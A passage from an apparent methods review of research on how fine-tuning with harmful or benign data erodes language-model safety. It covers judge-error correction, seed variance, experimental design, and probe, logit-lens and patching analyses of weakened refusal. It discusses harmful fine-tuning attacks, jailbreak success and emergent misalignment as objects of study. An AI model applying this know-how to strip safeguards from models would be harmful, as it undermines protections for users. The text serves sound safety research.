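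Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. It also found that three of the judges correctly labelled only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the others had mislabelled, which is far below chance. The judges therefore tended to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote won't remove errors that most of them share.

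### Should incoherent responses be removed?

A coherence filter removes meaningless responses before researchers count the harmful ones. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely, often use a judge model to score coherence from 0 to 100 and keep only responses above 50. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without a filter, a judge may count gibberish as misaligned, so the measured misalignment rate rises as the model becomes less fluent.

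The filter can itself introduce bias if it removes more responses from one arm than from the other. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports results for models fine-tuned on two harmless datasets, one about aesthetic preferences and the other about scatological ones. Each model produced 1,200 responses.

| Training data | Coherent responses | Misaligned responses | Share of coherent responses | Share of all responses |
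|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The gap between the datasets is 1.4 points among coherent responses but only 0.6 points among all responses. Both ways of counting are valid. Counting only coherent responses measures how often a model is misaligned when it makes sense, while counting all responses measures how often a user would receive a coherent but misaligned answer.

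The share of all responses that are misaligned can also fall because fewer responses are coherent. In an experiment reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, researchers altered a model's activations by increasing amounts to make it more misaligned. At the highest setting, every coherent response was misaligned, but so few responses were coherent that the overall rate fell. Someone who saw only the overall rate might have thought the model was becoming less misaligned.

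Researchers should therefore report the share of coherent responses in each arm next to the harmfulness rates, with and without the coherence filter. They should also report the cut-off, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses 50 for most of its experiments but 99 for some. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) checks whether its ranking of models changes with coherence cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70. Perplexity is also useful because it doesn't depend on the judge, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring it.

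### Correcting the rates for judge errors

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the equation to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For the two models at the start of this section, this gives

- first model: (0.305 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 30%
- second model: (0.445 − 0.25) ÷ 0.65 = 30%

The correction removes the false gap, but it becomes unstable when the TPR is close to the FPR, that is, when the judge flags harmless responses almost as often as harmful ones. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the formula divides by their difference, 0.1, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the estimate.

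The correction also needs separate error rates for each model. If the researchers used the average false positive rate of 0.15 for both, the corrected rates would be 20.7% and 39.3%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to nearly 19.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing how accurately two models answered biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but one judge's uncorrected verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made it look 33.0 points less accurate. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the judge was too poor for the correction to give a useful estimate, and the 95% interval ran from 63.5 points worse to 52.8 points better.

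Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about sharing error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that it works when the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is really correct (or, here, harmful), not on features such as length or style. That assumption is hard to defend for benign and harmful fine-tuning, which can change both length and style.

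They also give a formula for the uncertainty in a corrected rate. Let p be the observed rate, t the corrected rate and n the number of responses that the judge scored. People have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses to estimate the judge's errors. The variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)².

The first term comes from the limited number of test responses, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. Suppose the judge scores 500 responses from each of the two example models, and people label a random 200 of them, about 60 harmful and 140 harmless. The 95% intervals for the difference between the models are then roughly as follows.

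| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, uncorrected | 14 points | ±6 points |
| Judge corrected with each arm's error rates | 0 points | ±12.5 points |
| Human labels only | 0 points | ±9 points |

The uncorrected result has a narrow interval but is wrong. Correcting it takes 400 human labels, and in this example those labels alone would give a narrower interval than the corrected estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between models' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human labels alone.

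A method called prediction-powered inference uses both sources. It starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in sample).

The researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the human rate. The labelled responses should be a random sample from each arm, so a sample selected by the judge's verdicts, like the one in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, would need reweighting first.

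This was generally the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it overestimated the difference on the biology questions, giving 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends publishing TPR − FPR for each model, with an interval for the difference between models, and making a weaker claim when those figures are poor.

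## What should be held equal, and how many runs are needed?

Harmful data usually remove refusals in fewer steps than benign data, so two runs usually can't be matched on both training length and the harmfulness of the resulting model. Researchers have to choose what to hold equal, and the right choice depends on the question they want to answer.

### Six matching rules

| Held equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
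|---|---|---|
| Steps | Which data do more damage in a given number of updates? | Examples and tokens seen, harmfulness reached |
| Examples seen | Which data do more damage per example? | Steps, if the batch sizes differ; tokens |
| Training loss | How much damage comes with fitting the data to a given level? | How far the loss had to fall, and in how many steps |
| Distance moved in the weights | Which data push the weights in a more damaging direction? | Which weights moved, and what the model learned |
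| Performance on the training task | How much safety does it cost to learn a task this well? | Steps and settings |
| Harmfulness reached | Do equally harmful models differ internally? | Steps, settings and everything else that training changed |

Two fine-tuning runs with the same number of steps process the same number of examples only if their batch sizes match. Qi and colleagues' 50-step harmful run used a batch size of 10, so it processed 500 examples, counting repeats. At the batch size of 128 that they used for benign data, 50 steps would process 6,400 examples, and 500 examples would take about four steps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares fine-tuning attacks from different papers by three counts: unique examples, steps, and steps multiplied by batch size. The third count still treats 100 examples seen five times as equal to 500 examples seen once.

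Comparisons at different step counts can also give different answers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmful fine-tuning of three versions of Llama-2-7B, each with a different kind of protective training. After 5 epochs, a classifier flagged 42.63%, 13.02% and 1.00% of their responses as harmful. After 100 epochs, the figures were 54.94%, 55.79% and 52.50%. The versions lost their safety at very different speeds but ended with similar percentages of harmful responses. These were different starting models trained on the same data, but two datasets could produce the same pattern.

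Equal training loss doesn't ensure that both models have learned their data equally well. A chat model would normally refuse harmful requests, so it gives harmful answers a low probability before training, and the loss on harmful data tends to start higher. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0 on the harmful data and 1.2 on the benign data, and training stops at 1.0 for both. The loss has fallen by half on the harmful data but by only a sixth on the benign data. A model can also lower its training loss on a small dataset by memorising the examples. Measuring the loss on unseen examples and reporting how far it fell partly addresses these problems.

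### Which kind of distance?

Distance in the weights is a poor guide to what a model has lost. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this for forgetting in general, without looking at safety. They trained a small image classifier on a new task and checked which measures of change predicted the loss of an old skill. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured it. A measure of change in the model's outputs, the KL divergence, explained 96%. For a prompt x, it is

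KL = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)],

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each output y. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over prompts from the new task.

The relationship was weaker in language models. KL explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, which means KL explained about 27% of the variation. That paper estimates KL from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the lower figure. Still, no single distance has been shown to be the right one to match on.

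KL is also hard to compare between arms if researchers measure it on each arm's own training prompts. In the harmful arm, it then mostly reflects the switch from refusing to answering, which is the outcome under study, while in the benign arm it mostly reflects changes in style and content. Researchers can avoid this by measuring both models on the same prompts and reporting results separately for harmful and harmless ones.

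The number format used in training can also create a misleading difference in how sparse the weight changes look. Some researchers had argued that reinforcement learning changes only a few of a model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit format so coarse that very small updates round to no change. When they trained in a 32-bit format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. If one arm of a safety experiment used a lower learning rate, its weight changes could look sparse for the same reason.

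### The case for a capability target

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should fix a capability goal and let it determine the other settings, because most published settings are arbitrary. They compare two widely cited methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The papers introducing these methods differ in the layers trained, the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the test questions and the judge, so readers can't tell from them which method works better. Developers normally choose the settings and checkpoint that do best on held-out examples of their task, so measuring safety at that point tests a model that somebody might use.

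The choice of checkpoint matters in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results. Accuracy was usually highest after the fifth epoch, by which time the early rise in harmfulness had largely reversed in the larger models. On average, the two 8-billion-parameter models ended training about as harmful as they started. Stopping every run after one epoch would have shown more damage, but a developer would probably have kept training those models.

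This argument works well for comparing two benign datasets or two training methods, but it is much harder to apply to harmful data. Mathematics problems have correct answers, but the closest thing to accuracy on a harmful dataset is how well the model answers new harmful requests. That is the harm the researcher wants to measure, so matching on it would amount to matching on harmfulness. Some benign data have a milder form of this problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that Alpaca has no standard measure of capability either.

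One way around this is to put the same measurable task in both arms. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* comes close to this design in its experiments. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, replacing some of the school mathematics problems with harmful examples. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Share of harmful examples | Responses flagged as harmful | Mathematics accuracy |
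|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05% | 12.23% |
| 5% | 10.68% | 11.83% |
| 15% | 19.06% | 10.90% |
| 25% | 27.85% | 10.53% |

Harmfulness rose more than tenfold while accuracy fell by less than two points, so differences in how well the models learned mathematics can hardly explain the rise in harmfulness. Similar accuracy is a weak control, though, because none of the models was good at mathematics. The harmful examples also replaced mathematics problems, which may be why accuracy fell. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of problems fixed and add either harmful examples or harmless ones of the same length. It would also address the narrower question of what harmful examples add to a benign dataset.

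Searching for the most damaging settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, helps a developer assess the risk of releasing a model. It is a poor starting point for studying mechanisms, because the most damaging trials in the benign and harmful arms may have different learning rates and training lengths. The highest-scoring of many noisy trials also tends to look more harmful than it is. If 40 settings were equally damaging and each measurement had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 6.5 points too high on average.

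### Why equal harmfulness can mislead

Researchers comparing the internals of two models have good reason to match them on harmfulness, since a badly damaged model may look different inside from a slightly damaged one. Leong and colleagues did this by selecting the checkpoints with the most similar harmfulness scores. But this often pairs an early checkpoint from one run with a late one from the other. If the harmful run reaches 50% compliance after 10 steps and the benign run after 400, the benign model has had 390 more steps in which its style, format and general ability could change. Any of those changes could show up as an internal difference.

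Compliance also levels off while the model keeps changing. The table below uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes for the benign arm. It tracks how well a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Harmful requests answered | Harmful data | Benign data, outcome A | Benign data, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | step 5: 0.96 | step 100: 0.96 | step 100: 0.98 |
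| 50% | step 10: 0.91 | step 400: 0.90 | step 400: 0.97 |
| 80% | step 20: 0.84 | step 1,500: 0.85 | step 1,500: 0.97 |
| 81% | step 50: 0.70 | not reached | not reached |

Suppose the researcher saves only the final checkpoints, which answer 81% and 80% of harmful requests. The probe scores are 0.70 after fine-tuning on harmful data and either 0.85 or 0.97 after fine-tuning on benign data. In both cases, the researcher would naturally conclude that harmful data destroy recognition and benign data leave it mostly intact.

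Plotting the probe score against harmfulness for every checkpoint in each run distinguishes A from B. In A, the two arms have nearly the same probe score at every level of harmfulness they share, and the harmful model's score is lower at the end only because training continued after compliance had levelled off. In B, the arms already differ at 50% and are further apart at 80%, so the difference doesn't depend on which pair of checkpoints the researcher picks.

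Shenfeld and colleagues similarly plotted forgetting against KL. Models trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning fell on a single curve, and so did models trained on two different sets of labels. When they used changes in the models' activations instead of KL, the training methods produced separate curves. Whether two arms "follow the same path" can therefore depend on the measure. Researchers have to choose the measure in advance, because someone who tries several and reports one can obtain either answer. One candidate is the cumulative drift of the weights towards a danger direction, which Wang and colleagues track throughout training.

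Matching on harmfulness creates two more problems, which using whole runs only partly solves. Many benign runs never produce a very harmful model. The easiest way to get a benign model that answers 80% of harmful requests is to raise the learning rate, which brings back the confound that matching was supposed to remove. The benign models that reach that level may also be unusual.

Measurement noise also affects the selection. Among many checkpoints, the two with the closest scores match partly by luck, and their true harmfulness may differ by several points. A simple remedy is to select the checkpoints using half of the test prompts and report their harmfulness on the other half. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, where they used half of a model's responses to identify the prompts that broke it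 most often and scored the model on the rest.

### How much does an identical recipe vary?

Training seeds may not explain all of the nine-point spread, from 73% to 82%, that Fraser and colleagues found for one Llama-3.2-1B recipe. They tested the models at a temperature of 0.7, so the spread also includes random variation from generating the answers. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often.

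Fraser and colleagues put the same 440 requests to a single model five times to see how much the answers alone could vary. The results differed enough that a researcher who ran only one test might have interpreted them differently by chance, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned Llama models, but not clearly that of the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed could have found a decrease.

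The benign and harmful fine-tuning arms should use the same sampling temperature. A temperature of zero removes the randomness in the answers, but it may miss harmful responses that ordinary users would see. Generating several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores is a good alternative.

### When is a gap larger than sampling error?

If a model's true compliance rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n prompts is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a rate near 50% on 440 prompts, this is

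√(0.5 × 0.5 / 440) = 2.4 points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is √2 times that of a single rate, or 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% threshold, 6.6 points, so measured rates of 48% and 54% could come from two equally compliant models.

The threshold is lower when both models answer the same prompts, because they tend to get the same verdicts on the easy and difficult ones. If their verdicts differ on only 20% of the prompts, the threshold is about 4.2 points.

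Sampling error might explain much of the nine-point spread in Fraser and colleagues' results. If five models had the same true rate of 78%, their measured rates would still span more than 7.7 points about one time in twenty, and the nine-point spread was the most extreme among several models, datasets and epochs. This calculation probably overstates the role of chance, since all five models answered the same prompts. But the spread alone doesn't prove that seeds matter a great deal.

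Results can vary widely with the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares two protective methods after harmful fine-tuning, and one of them had harmfulness rates of 15.74%, 44.35% and 36.91% with three different seeds. The safety test had 699 prompts, so sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. In the paper's main results, which come from a single seed, this method looked clearly better than its rival (15.74% against 27.47%), but the ranking changed with the seed. Ordinary chat models may vary less than models specially trained to resist fine-tuning, where one run may break through the protection and another may not.

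Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that changing only the training seed had a large effect on scores. They trained a model to reason in Greek three times and tested it at a temperature of zero, so there was no randomness in the answers. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured until then. They had spent weeks building five new datasets to fix a problem they could not distinguish from noise.

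### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Studies of fine-tuning data are meant to establish how a dataset affects models in general, or at least how it affects one starting model whenever it is trained the same way. A single run is one observation of that effect. Testing the resulting model on more prompts measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show what would have happened with another seed. The training run is therefore the unit of replication, and a study with one run per arm has a sample size of one in each arm, even if it scores thousands of answers.

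Suppose the true compliance rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows how large the gap between two arms must be to exceed both kinds of variation at the 95% level.

| Design, for each arm | Answers scored | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 440 prompts | 440 | 12.9 points |
| 1 run, 44,000 prompts | 44,000 | 11.1 points |
| 5 runs, 440 prompts | 2,200 | 5.8 points |

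A hundred times as many prompts barely helps, while four extra runs cut the required gap by more than half. (The table treats the variation between seeds as known. A researcher who has to estimate it from the five runs in each arm needs a gap of about 6.8 points.)

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds per arm:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. With this many seeds, a study has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If σ is 4 points, a difference of 10 points takes about 4 seeds per arm and a difference of 5 points takes about 14. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed 11 seeds for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, and could afford neither.

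Three runs give only a very rough estimate of σ, which limits the formula's accuracy. The three Greek scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true value is about 2 to 28. With five runs, the interval would narrow to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. This calculation is hardly necessary for a gap as large as the 64 points between harmful data and Alpaca in the 2023 study. Internal measures usually show smaller differences, and their variation between seeds may be unknown, so a pilot study with several seeds is worthwhile.

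Repeating fine-tuning with new seeds also can't show how much the result depends on the starting model. Chang and colleagues built 150 one-billion-parameter models from 25 pretraining datasets. They pretrained three models on each dataset, then ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, the ranking disagreed with the one based on six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

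The percentages may not carry over to benign or harmful fine-tuning, because the models were not fine-tuned on either kind of data afterwards. Still, they suggest that five seeds on each of two chat models are a stronger basis for a general claim than ten seeds on one.

### A worked design

The following design tests whether benign and harmful data erode safety by the same mechanism. It is crossed, meaning it includes every combination of the factors.

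| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Harmful requests with harmful answers; harmless requests worded to draw refusals, with harmless answers; two ordinary benign datasets | 4 |
| Method | LoRA; full fine-tuning | 2 |
| Learning rate | Low, middle and high, with LoRA's rates ten times those of full fine-tuning | 3 |
| Starting model | Two chat models from different developers | 2 |
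| Seed | Five per combination | 5 |

This makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 240 runs. All four datasets have the same number of examples, similar answer lengths and the same prompt template. Every run has the same batch size and number of steps, so each sees the same number of examples. Each run saves eight checkpoints, most of them early, when harmful data erode safety. Testing all 1,920 checkpoints on 440 prompts produces 844,800 answers.

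A researcher without enough compute for this could run all 48 combinations of data, method, learning rate and starting model with one seed, then add four more seeds for each of the 16 combinations at the middle learning rate. That takes 48 + 64 = 112 runs and still shows whether the learning rate changes the pattern, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the noise at the low and high rates.

Crossing the factors makes smaller average differences between datasets detectable. Each dataset has 60 runs in the full design, so a comparison of two datasets uses 60 runs per arm. With σ at 4 points, the formula above gives a 90% chance of detecting an average difference of 2.4 points, compared with about 8 points for a single combination with five runs per arm. However, all 120 runs come from only two starting models.

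At each checkpoint, the researcher records:

- the share of harmful requests answered, and the quality of the answers
- the quality of answers to harmless requests of similar difficulty, and the share of coherent responses
- the loss on unseen examples from the training dataset, and a general capability score
- the KL divergence from the starting model on a shared set of prompts
- two internal measures, one for recognition of harm and one for willingness to comply

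People also label a random sample of answers from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from.

For the internal measures, *DataShield* provides two usable directions in the model's activations. One is the average difference between harmless and harmful prompts, taken at the last token of the prompt. The other is the average difference between accepting and refusing the same prompt. The layer-by-layer harmfulness probe of Leong and colleagues could replace the first. *DataShield* takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, so a study that also trains on Alpaca should derive the directions from other prompts, because the measure might otherwise reflect familiarity with the dataset.

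Plots of these measures can show only that an internal change accompanies the loss of safety. To test whether the change causes the loss, the researcher also takes a checkpoint that answers about half of the harmful requests, shifts its activations along one direction back to their values in the starting model, and counts how many refusals return.

Before training, the researcher writes down which results would support which conclusion.

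| Conclusion | Internal measures plotted against harmfulness | Effect of reversing the change |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | The arms stay within a margin fixed in advance, for both methods and both starting models | Reversing the same change restores a similar share of refusals in both arms |
| Different mechanisms | The arms separate at equal harmfulness, in the same direction at every learning rate and by more than the seeds vary | Reversing one change restores refusals in one arm but not in the other |
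| Neither | The arms separate only at some settings, or vary too much between seeds to tell | Reversing either change restores few refusals in both arms |

The margin in the first row matters because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. With few seeds, the results of almost any two arms will overlap. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval has to lie within the margin, as in Alderete and colleagues' equivalence test. Each run contributes one number to the sample for that interval, such as its probe score at 50% compliance.

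The two ordinary benign datasets provide a check on the second row. If they differ from each other as much as either differs from the harmful data, the experiment shows that datasets differ, but not that harmfulness is the reason. If the path for the harmless requests worded to draw refusals matches that of the harmful data, while ordinary benign data follow a different path, the difference is more likely due to training against refusal than to the harmful content of the answers.

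The benign models may also never answer more than a few percent of harmful requests at any of the three learning rates. The results could then show that benign data do less damage under these conditions, but the two arms would share no level of harmfulness at which to compare their mechanisms.

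## Do published claims about mechanism survive these checks?

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong et al., 2024) makes the clearest published claim that two kinds of fine-tuning data erode safety by different mechanisms. Leong and colleagues found that signals of harmfulness faded in a model's upper layers after training on harmful data but not after training on identity-shifting data. Differences in training settings can't easily explain this result. But the experiment doesn't show that harmful content caused the difference, and it didn't include ordinary benign data. Several later studies of mechanism examined the internals of models trained on only one kind of data, so any contrast they draw with the other kind is an inference.

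### A comparison at equal harmfulness

Leong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two arms. The harmful arm used ten AdvBench requests with answers written by a model without safety training. The other used the ten identity-shifting examples from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. Both arms ran for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 10, or five steps in total. The average harmfulness score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5 in both arms. The researchers then analyzed the internals of the checkpoints with the most similar scores.

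This design rules out many confounds, because both arms used the same starting model, number of examples, number of steps and judge, and the two models ended up similarly damaged. Matching on harmfulness can pair an early checkpoint from one run with a late one from the other, but this hardly matters here because both runs lasted only five steps.

To look for harmfulness inside the models, the researchers fitted a probe at each layer of the original chat model. They used about 55 harmful and 55 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token of each. The probe's direction was the difference between the two averages,

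d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless),

and a prompt's score depended on how far its activations lay along d. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models and tested them on other prompts.

In the original model, the probes separated harmful and harmless prompts well from about layer 14 onwards. The results looked almost the same after training on identity-shifting data. After training on harmful data, the separation held through the middle layers but dropped sharply beyond layer 19. The researchers concluded that harmful data disrupt the transmission of harmfulness signals in the upper layers, while identity-shifting data do not.

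### What the two arms did not share

Only the harmful arm's training data contained harmful prompts. Its five steps taught the model to respond differently to requests much like those in the probe's test set, while the identity-shifting examples taught it a new way of responding to everything. Harmful data shifted the activations much further on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and identity-shifting data shifted them about equally on both. The training prompts could produce this pattern even if the content of the answers had no effect. A third arm trained on the harmless requests that Wang and colleagues worded to draw refusals could test this.

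The system prompts also differed during training. Leong and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models without these prompts and found no notable change in harmfulness, so they left the prompts out of the later analysis. This result makes a missing identity prompt a less likely explanation for the low harmfulness that Wang and colleagues measured after identity-shifting training.

The experiment used a single chat model. The researchers report how much the probe results varied over five seeds, but they don't mention repeating the fine-tuning. They also don't say whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning, although they followed settings from Qi and colleagues, whose main Llama 2 runs used full fine-tuning.

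Finally, Qi and colleagues wrote the identity-shifting data to make a model obedient, so the data are not benign in the ordinary sense. Leong and colleagues describe both of their datasets as attacks, and their result provides little evidence about the effects of fine-tuning a model on Alpaca or Dolly.

### Did the model lose recognition or refusal?

The probe may have measured refusal as much as recognition of harm. A chat template adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark where it ends. Zhao and colleagues, cited at the start, compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with harmless ones.

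To show that the two directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Shifting the activations of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The test shows that the directions have different effects, but models also use "No" to refuse, so a shift towards refusal could have produced that answer regardless of whether the model judged the request harmful.

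Leong and colleagues fitted their probes at the end of the prompt, on a model that reliably refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. A direction fitted there can't separate the harmfulness of a request from the model's upcoming refusal. When the direction stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests in the upper layers, the refusal signal may have weakened while recognition of harm survived elsewhere.

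Two findings favour this reading. The probes at layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after both kinds of training, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal judgment of harmfulness was robust to harmful fine-tuning. If this reading is right, the model still recognised harmful requests after both kinds of training, and the datasets differed in how they reduced refusal. Harmful data weakened the refusal signal itself, while identity-shifting data left it in place and overrode it with a stronger push towards answering.

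The researchers also infer that identity-shifting data moved the activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction, because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved equally far. Equal distances don't establish this, since both groups could have moved the same distance along the harmfulness direction, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

### When an old probe stops working

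A probe fitted on the original model can fail on the fine-tuned model either because fine-tuning erased the difference between how the model represents harmful and harmless prompts, or because it rotated that difference into a direction the probe doesn't measure.

Suppose the two groups of activations start 4 standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction. The chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one is then

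AUROC = Φ(4 / √2) = 0.998,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If fine-tuning rotates the difference by 80 degrees, the old probe picks up only 4 × cos 80°, or about 0.69 standard deviations, and its AUROC falls to 0.69. Shrinking the difference to 0.69 standard deviations without rotating it has exactly the same effect on the old probe. Fitting a new probe to the fine-tuned model's activations distinguishes the two cases.

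| What fine-tuning did | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rotated the difference by 80 degrees | 0.69 | 0.998 |
| Shrank the difference by 83% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Leong and colleagues reported only the old probe, so their result fits either explanation.

Rotation of this kind does seem to happen. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) extracted a small set of refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning. In one run, the alignment of harmful prompts with the original directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63. The average overlap between the old and new sets of directions was 0.69, where 1 would mean no change. Anyone who measured only along the original directions might have mistaken some of this rotation for loss. That run trained small edits to the activations and left the weights frozen, but LoRA training on ten harmful examples also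 worsened the same measures.

A new probe may score well by detecting the wording of the prompts, as the word-only classifier did in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Even a high score would not show whether later layers use the information the probe detects, which can only be tested by intervening on the activations.

### Reading the answer before the last layer

A language model's last layer turns activations into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to activations from earlier layers or from individual parts of the network. It shows which tokens, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", score highest at each stage.

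Leong and colleagues compared how fine-tuning on harmful data and on identity-shifting data changed the logits for the first word of an answer. Harmful data lowered the logits of typical refusal words by 7.0 on average, against 3.9 for identity-shifting data. The two averages cover different lists of words, but the difference remains when only the eight words on both lists are counted, with average reductions of 8.0 for harmful data and 3.9 for identity-shifting data.

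The contrast between harmful and identity-shifting data shrinks when measured by differences between logits. Only these differences matter, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities. The gap between the words that training boosted and those it suppressed widened by 11.1 after harmful data and 7.8 after identity-shifting data.

The boosted words also suggest that data format is a confound. After harmful training, the largest increase was for "1", the start of a numbered list. After identity-shifting training, the largest increases were for "Ful" and "Of", which probably come from the scripted opening of those examples. The upper layers prepare the next word, so part of the internal difference may arise because one model is preparing a list and the other an introduction. Using answers with identical openings in both arms would rule out this explanation.

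*When Safety Routing Breaks* uses the logit lens on benign data. The researchers took their version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with about 10,000 extra safety examples and compared it before and after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they calculated

margin = highest refusal logit − highest compliance logit,

averaged over harmful prompts. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead. In the safe model, the refusal logit climbed through the late layers and finished ahead. After fine-tuning, it still climbed, but the compliance logit rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive. The researchers conclude that benign data leave the model's knowledge of harm largely intact and disrupt the step that turns it into a refusal.

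This resembles the identity-shifting result, in which a stronger push towards compliance also overrode a refusal signal that was still present. The two papers don't establish that harmful data weaken the refusal signal while all other data merely override it, because they used different models, training sets and lists of words. The 2026 researchers also didn't fine-tune a model on harmful data. They used harmful examples only to calculate a reference gradient for ranking the benign ones, so their results can't show whether the pattern is specific to benign data. An obvious next experiment would be to repeat the analysis after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with the same recipe.

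### What swapping activations can prove

The logit lens only describes what happens inside a model. Activation patching intervenes, by copying activations from one model into another while both process the same prompt. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the researchers copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. They measured

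effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin),

so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the safe model's preference for refusal.

Patching the last layer gave an effect of 96.9%, and the researchers call that layer the dominant cause of the change. However, after the last layer, the model only rescales the activations and converts them into logits. If fine-tuning barely changed those two operations, copying in the safe model's last-layer activations reproduces the safe model's output, so the effect would be close to 100% wherever the damage had occurred. The same problem affects the reverse test, in which patching the fine-tuned model's last-layer activations into the safe model removed its preference for refusal.

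The results at earlier layers are more informative. If a patch at layer 20 restored most of the margin, the later layers must still be able to turn healthy activations into a refusal, so the damage would lie before layer 20. If it restored little, either the later layers are damaged or they are drawing on altered activations from earlier tokens in the prompt. The measured effect grew with depth. This supports damage in the late layers, but it is weaker evidence than the 96.9% figure appears to be.

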